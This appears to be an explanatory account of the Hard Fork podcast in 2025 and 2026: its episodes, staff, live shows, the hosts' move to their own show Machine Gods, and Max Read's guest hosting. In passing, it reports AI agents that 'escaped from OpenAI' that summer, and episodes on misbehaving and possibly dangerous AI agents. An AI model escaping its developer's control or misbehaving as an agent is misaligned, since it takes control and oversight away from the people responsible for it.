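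Roose and Newton released a 33-minute episode on the Sunday. OpenAI's agreement was supposed to rule out the same two uses that Anthropic had objected to, so they asked whether the two contracts really differed or whether the administration was pursuing a political vendetta. They had to return to the story the following Friday because OpenAI was already reworking its deal. The emergency episode reached listeners within two days, but some of what it explained was still changing.

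The hosts' holiday episode of 26 December 2025 was a single interview about why AI had not yet transformed science. They had also given whole episodes to interviews with some heads of companies. In weeks off, they ran episodes of other Times podcasts. One of these, from The Ezra Klein Show in March 2026, was an interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It lasted an hour and 40 minutes, much longer than anything Roose and Newton had made that spring.

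The hosts also made predictions and resolutions around each new year. On 19 December 2025 they made their predictions for 2026, in an episode that also covered the bankruptcy of the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and included a Christmas song. On 2 January 2026 they reviewed how they had done on their 2025 resolutions, made new ones and answered listeners' questions.

### Changing their minds in public

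On Longform, Roose had praised the freedom to be unsure on a podcast and return to a subject later. Going back over old resolutions is a small example of that. In October 2026, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the hosts promised "considered uncertainty" on their new show. They also said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", because journalism that makes room only for panic can leave people feeling hopeless.

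Hard Fork's weekly schedule made it easy to hear opposing views. The week after the "AI 2027" episode, the hosts interviewed the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that AI might take decades to transform society. A columnist could also publish opposing pieces in successive weeks, but each would need its own argument and conclusion, whereas podcast hosts can put an objection to a guest and leave the matter open.

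The drawback is that a change of mind is easy to miss. A newspaper can attach a correction to the original article, so that later readers see both. A podcast host who has changed their mind usually says so in another episode, perhaps 40 minutes in, and anyone who heard only the first one goes on believing it. The freedom to revisit a subject also does little for listeners unless the hosts use it, and Max Long complained that most of the critics' points never came up again after July 2025.

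### The people in the credits

Newton's farewell column gives the fullest account of who did what. It is a thank-you note, so he is generous to everyone, and he gives almost no dates.

Paula Szuchman ran the Times audio department when Hard Fork started. For the first several months, she got up before dawn to edit each week's episode and get it ready to publish. Before the launch, Kelly Doe and her design team gave the show an electric yellow-green colour scheme and pixelated pictograms. Jen Poyant was the first executive producer. Newton says she asked questions that helped the hosts understand what they wanted to make, then cleared the way for them to make it.

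The weekly team was small. Besides Land, Newton names Whitney Jones, who made a chaotic creative process calmer and more sustainable, and Rachel Cohn, who spoke for the audience. Cohn quickly noticed ideas that would bore, confuse or annoy listeners, and she reliably had better ones. This was useful on a show about AI because the hosts were deep in the subject and the audience was mixed.

Cohn also appeared on air. The notes to the episode *A.I. Accelerates in Paris + Can A.I. Fix Your Love Life?* list her as both a producer and a guest. She had followed all the advice an AI tool on the dating app Hinge gave her about her profile, and she described the results before the hosts interviewed Hinge's chief executive. In May 2026, the last part of an episode covered another staff experiment, in which a producer went to "attention school".

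Vjeran Pavic, who had worked with Newton at The Verge, took over from Poyant and changed the show's approach to video. Cohn left with the hosts and became a senior producer at Machine Gods.

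## Live shows, video and the change of hosts, 2025 to 2026

On 24 June 2025, Roose and Newton recorded Hard Fork in front of an audience for the first time. They normally recorded in a small studio in the Times's San Francisco bureau. Nearly 700 people came to the SFJAZZ Center, a concert hall in the same city. Tickets had sold out before the hosts announced any guests, and some people had flown in from Seattle, New York and Switzerland.

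### The first Hard Fork Live

The evening was more like a variety show than a normal Friday episode. According to the New York Times transcript, the hosts came down separate staircases, each leading part of a brass band. Newton found the door at the bottom locked with seconds to go, and someone from the venue ran up with the keys. Roose showed slides of AI programs' attempts to improve his appearance, most of which gave him another man's face. Daniel Lurie, the mayor of San Francisco, made a surprise visit and filmed a short video with the hosts for his social media accounts.

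Two of the guests ran technology companies outside the AI race. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe talked about how Silicon Valley could speed up house building and medical research, according to The New York Times' *Hard Fork Live, Part 2* (2025). Kathryn Zealand of Skip brought $5,000 powered trousers for people who have trouble walking, and the hosts tested them on a stair-climbing machine.

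The interview with Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, got the most attention. Newton writes in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that Altman asked backstage for "interesting questions only". Newton told him to feel free to tease the hosts in return, and Altman replied that he doesn't strike first but does strike back.

Roose and Newton had planned to thank their families, review OpenAI's year and explain that they had no part in the Times's lawsuit against the company. Altman and Lightcap walked on stage before the hosts could do so. Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy".

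He was referring to a dispute within the copyright case. The Times's lawyers had asked that OpenAI keep its records of ChatGPT conversations during the case. Altman objected that this would include chats users had asked the company to delete. Newton points out that the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted work, so the Times had an obvious reason to want to see what the chatbot had written.

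Altman pressed Roose for his opinion of the lawsuit, and Roose asked if Altman was trying to get him fired. After Altman explained why privacy mattered, one of the hosts said it must be hard "when someone does something with your data that you don't really want". PC Gamer, a video games magazine, reported the remark and compared the two executives' entrance to that of professional wrestlers.

On stage, the guests said that staff had pushed them out early. The hosts believed this at first, but later decided that the guests had come out unprompted to rattle them. Altman apologised by email that night for taking the joke too far. The apology fits the hosts' reading of his remarks about the lawsuit, but it doesn't settle who sent him on stage. Newton concluded that Altman now followed only his own rules, though a few awkward minutes are weak evidence for that.

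The interview also covered AI's effect on jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Lightcap said OpenAI had seen no evidence of companies replacing entry-level workers wholesale. The hosts replied that junior programmers had written to the show after losing their jobs. Altman conceded that whole categories of work might disappear, though he expected better jobs to replace them. He also admitted that OpenAI's o3 model made things up slightly more often than its predecessor, o1.

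### The second Hard Fork Live

The second Hard Fork Live took place on Wednesday 10 June 2026 at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts, also in San Francisco. The main guest was Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The New York Times released his interview on Friday 12 June as the first recording from the show's "second-ever live taping". *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Variety article that places the interview at a live event in April, which is almost certainly a mistake. Roose and Newton both count only two live shows, so there was no separate event in April. The hosts also had little reason to hold Nadella's interview for two months, since they had released the first show's Altman interview within three days.

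Nadella explained why he doubted AI would ever fully replace software developers and described his hopes for a new way to make money from Xbox. Cindy Cohn, a former head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, discussed the fight against corporate and government surveillance. Between the two interviews, Phil Mohun of Node described how local people reacted to robot dogs wearing the faces of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

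Dylan Field, who runs the design company Figma, appeared in the second recording, which the Times released on 17 June. He talked about Figma's "Design Is Dead" campaign and about Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive who had suddenly resigned from Figma's board. Field also said that a SpaceX filing estimated the market for business AI at $22.9 trillion. The Times corrected the figure to $22.7 trillion, but only in its notes to *‘Hard Fork’ Live Part 2* (2026). After Field's appearance, eight wooden robotic dolls sang, conducted by Dan Powell, the composer of the show's theme song.

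*‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3* (2026), the last recording, was the most useful for listeners trying to judge claims about AI. Before a dancing robot appeared, the hosts brought together on stage two views they had covered in separate episodes the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", expected an unprecedented acceleration soon, while the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread through society gradually.

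### From the studio to YouTube

Hard Fork had a YouTube channel by its first live show. It posted video of the whole event there before releasing the second half as a podcast, and the hosts recommended the video because of the props and costume changes.

Some of their other outings were also worth watching. Roose recalls that they wore Canadian hockey jerseys to interview Justin Trudeau, the former prime minister, recorded an episode at a gate in San Francisco's airport, and flew to Arizona to order body cream from an Amazon delivery drone. Most weeks, though, viewers saw two men talking in a cramped studio that the hosts later said had a "Soviet broom closet" look.

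Newton credits Vjeran Pavic, who took over in January 2026, with successfully overhauling how the team put the show on video. "Video-first" usually means planning a programme for viewers and also releasing the audio as a podcast. Hard Fork seems to have adopted this approach only partly, since it remained a weekly conversation that made sense without pictures, and the hosts did not get a set designed for video until they left.

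Newton gives no viewing figures to show how well the overhaul worked. Roose writes that the podcast was soon getting "respectable numbers", but doesn't give them, and that Time magazine put it on a list of the 100 best podcasts ever made. The sold-out halls show that the hosts had devoted fans in and around San Francisco, but 700 people are a tiny and unusually keen sample of the podcast's audience.

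### The Forkiverse and the locked archive

In January 2026 the hosts opened a small social network, the Forkiverse, with PJ Vogt, who presents the podcast Search Engine. The Forkiverse runs on Mastodon, free software that lets anyone set up a social network on their own server. People on one Mastodon server can follow and reply to people on another, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. The connected servers are part of a larger network called the fediverse.

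In Dot Social's *Building the internet you want to find, with Search Engine's PJ Vogt*, Vogt says he was interviewing Newton for an episode about surviving the "media apocalypse" when Newton suggested the fediverse as one possible remedy for the state of the internet. Vogt found the subject intimidating and asked listeners to write in if they wanted to hear more, which he admits was "kind of a dodge". They sent more emails than for almost any other episode. He concluded that people were tired of platforms that make everything easy and were willing to put up with something more awkward.

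Thousands of listeners joined the Forkiverse, though that number does not show how many kept posting. Mike McCue, who interviewed Vogt, was delighted, but he also runs Flipboard, which makes a product for browsing such networks. As journalism, the experiment resembled Roose's month with AI companions, because the hosts could explain the technology by using it with their listeners.

The Times charged for old episodes while the hosts looked for new ways to reach people. On Apple Podcasts in June 2026, only the two newest episodes were free, and the paper had marked earlier ones "Subscribers Only", including the week-old Nadella interview. In November, a podcast directory's copy of the Times's episode list showed nothing between the trailer of September 2022 and the episode of 30 October 2026, which suggests that the free feed held only a week or two of episodes. This made it harder for new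 listeners to check what the hosts had said about AI a year earlier, unless they paid or found the episode elsewhere.

### Why Roose and Newton left

Roose announced on Thursday 18 June 2026 that he was leaving the Times and that he and Newton would make their last Hard Fork episode in August. The Times had released Part 2 of the live show the day before, and it released Part 3 the day after.

Roose said he was leaving the Times because he and Newton, while discussing the podcast's future, had realised that they wanted to start a company together and "build something we would own". Newton's success with Platformer had convinced him that "not all journalists are bad with money". Roose had no complaints about the Times, which he called the best news organisation in America, and he found giving up a steady job "a little terrifying".

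Newton was an independent contractor who already owned a business, so he had less to give up. He blamed San Francisco, where he said the habit of founding companies is "quite contagious". He joked that the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI that summer might have caught it too, and were just "co-founding a message board".

Money probably mattered as well. Within about a week of the announcement, the two signed with United Talent Agency, which represents performers and media figures. In September, Ashley Carman of Bloomberg reported that possible partners were offering them as much as $5 million a year for the right to sell advertising on their next show. Her account, quoted in *Roose, Newton show could garner seven figures annually* (Roush, 2026), relies on unnamed sources and describes offers made before the hosts had chosen a partner, so it does not include what they eventually received.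 Owning the show and earning more from it were closely connected, since an owner can sell the advertising rights and keep the proceeds.

*The Times' Talent Trap* (Korach, 2026) lists the pair among several video and podcast stars who had left within months, along with the columnist Ross Douthat and the Hollywood reporter Kyle Buchanan. Korach writes that the departures irritated the paper's leaders, who had talked openly about turning the Times into a video powerhouse.

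The hosts stayed about three weeks longer than planned. They announced their new show on Wednesday 16 September, Newton published his farewell column on Thursday, and the last Roose and Newton episode, which ran for 84 minutes, came out on Friday the 18th. They discussed why leading AI companies were asking for regulation and why the Trump administration was turning them down, then answered listeners' questions about the show, technology and their plans.

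The New York Times lists the episode as "A.I. Safety Goes Mainstream + a 'Hard Fork' Exit AMA". The title is hard to reconcile with Newton's claim that the Bing conversation had made A.I. safety mainstream three and a half years earlier.

The Atlantic made Roose a contributing writer on 29 September (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*). His fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, about the race to build superintelligent AI, came out a week later.

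### Machine Gods

Roose and Newton each own half of Machine Gods Media, the company behind their new podcast. NPR distributes the show and sells its advertising (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*). The podcast launched in the week of 19 October 2026 and comes out on Wednesdays and Fridays, with one episode for interviews and one for news and analysis. The hosts make it mainly for YouTube, and NPR plans to air it on the radio in early 2027.

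Newton told Flynn and Fischer that radio was one reason for choosing NPR, because it reaches policymakers in Washington at a critical time for AI regulation. In NPR's announcement, he also praised the chance to offer free reporting to millions of people and mentioned the temptation for independent publications to "retreat behind a paywall".

Unlike Platformer as Newton first conceived it, Machine Gods depends on advertisers and on viewers on a platform that Google owns. Carman noted that Meta, Google and Amazon were among the 15 biggest podcast sponsors in July 2026. The hosts no longer work for a company that is suing OpenAI, but they may now end up covering companies that help pay for the show.

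Newton and Roose call their approach "AI realism". In *Introducing Machine Gods* (2026), they place themselves between sceptics, who think large language models have flaws that will keep them from superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to push the technology forward as fast as possible. They promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, to report what people can usefully do with AI, and to admit when they do not know what to think. They believe the outcome still depends on choices people make over the next few years.

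This is a reasonable way to run a news programme, but "realism" is a flattering name for it, since the sceptics and accelerationists also think they are being realistic. The hosts write that the people warning of danger have "been right about a lot of things for a long time". This commits the hosts to the view that AI is powerful and will probably become much more so, which is not halfway between the two camps. They also argue that both camps have interests that influence their opinions, but they don't apply the same test to themselves, although they have just started a company devoted to AI.

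Their first guests fit the promise to take warnings seriously. The opening episode covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response. In the second, the hosts interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

### Hard Fork with Max Read

Newton called the episode of 18 September Hard Fork's final one, but the Times kept the name and the podcast feed. A week later, subscribers received an episode of The Ezra Klein Show in which Klein interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 1 October the Times released a two-minute notice that Max Read would be guest host "for the next few months", joined by Times reporters and outside experts. The feed had also changed hosts when Sway ended, but that time the show's name changed too.

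Read was not a complete stranger to them. He writes a weekly newsletter, Read Max, and had been a guest in June 2023, on *Reddit Revolts + MrBeast’s YouTube Empire + Peak Trust and Safety?* (2023). Five of the episodes from his first six weeks show how he and the Times changed the programme:

| Date (2026) | Title | Guests | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | A.I. Agents: Cute, Cuddly and Maybe Catastrophically Dangerous? | Erin Griffith, Mike Isaac, Eli Tan | 53 minutes |
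| 9 October | Anthropic’s Quest to Give A.I. Morals | Elizabeth Dias, Erin Griffith, David Wallace-Wells | 44 minutes |
| 30 October | Are We in an A.I. Bubble? We're About to Find Out. | Erin Griffith, Mike Isaac, Jasmine Sun | 54 minutes |
| 6 November | Why the Tech Right Lost Big This Week | Erin Griffith, Ezra Klein, Theodore Schleifer | 68 minutes |
| 10 November | The Jensen Huang Affair | Stephen Witt | 31 minutes |

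Each title now names one subject instead of three, although the 30 October episode, on Anthropic's plans to go public, also included a round-up of the week's news. One host and a changing panel have replaced the fixed pair of hosts. Griffith, who covers start-ups for the Times, appears in four of the five episodes and is the closest Read has to a regular partner. The midweek special of 10 November, on a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, continued the old practice of emergency episodes.

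The change in guests matters more. Seven of the nine work for the Times, and none works for an AI company. Roose and Newton had discussed Claude's constitution with Amanda Askell of Anthropic. On 9 October Read discussed a similar subject with Dias, the paper's national religion correspondent, who described Anthropic's private meetings with religious scholars about AI consciousness and how to make Claude "good". The panel also talked about the company's differences with the Vatican and new belief systems in Silicon Valley.

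A religion reporter can notice things about such a meeting that a technology columnist might miss, and she doesn't need the company's goodwill for the next interview. But nobody from Anthropic was there to answer follow-up questions. The new line-up also removes the conflict of interest from Newton's engagement to an Anthropic employee, though the Times's lawsuit remains an issue for a panel of mostly Times staff.

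AI is still the main subject, but Read tends to approach it through religion, money and politics. After the midterm elections, he, Griffith and Klein discussed how hostility to AI, data centres and billionaires had affected the results. Read and Schleifer, who covers billionaires for the Times, then ranked the technology industry's biggest political donors by how much they had got for their money. The ranking was the closest any of these episodes came to the comic games Roose and Newton used to finish with.

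Read was still hosting on 6 November. The Times had introduced him as host for "the next few months" without naming a permanent host, leaving open who would present Hard Fork in 2027.
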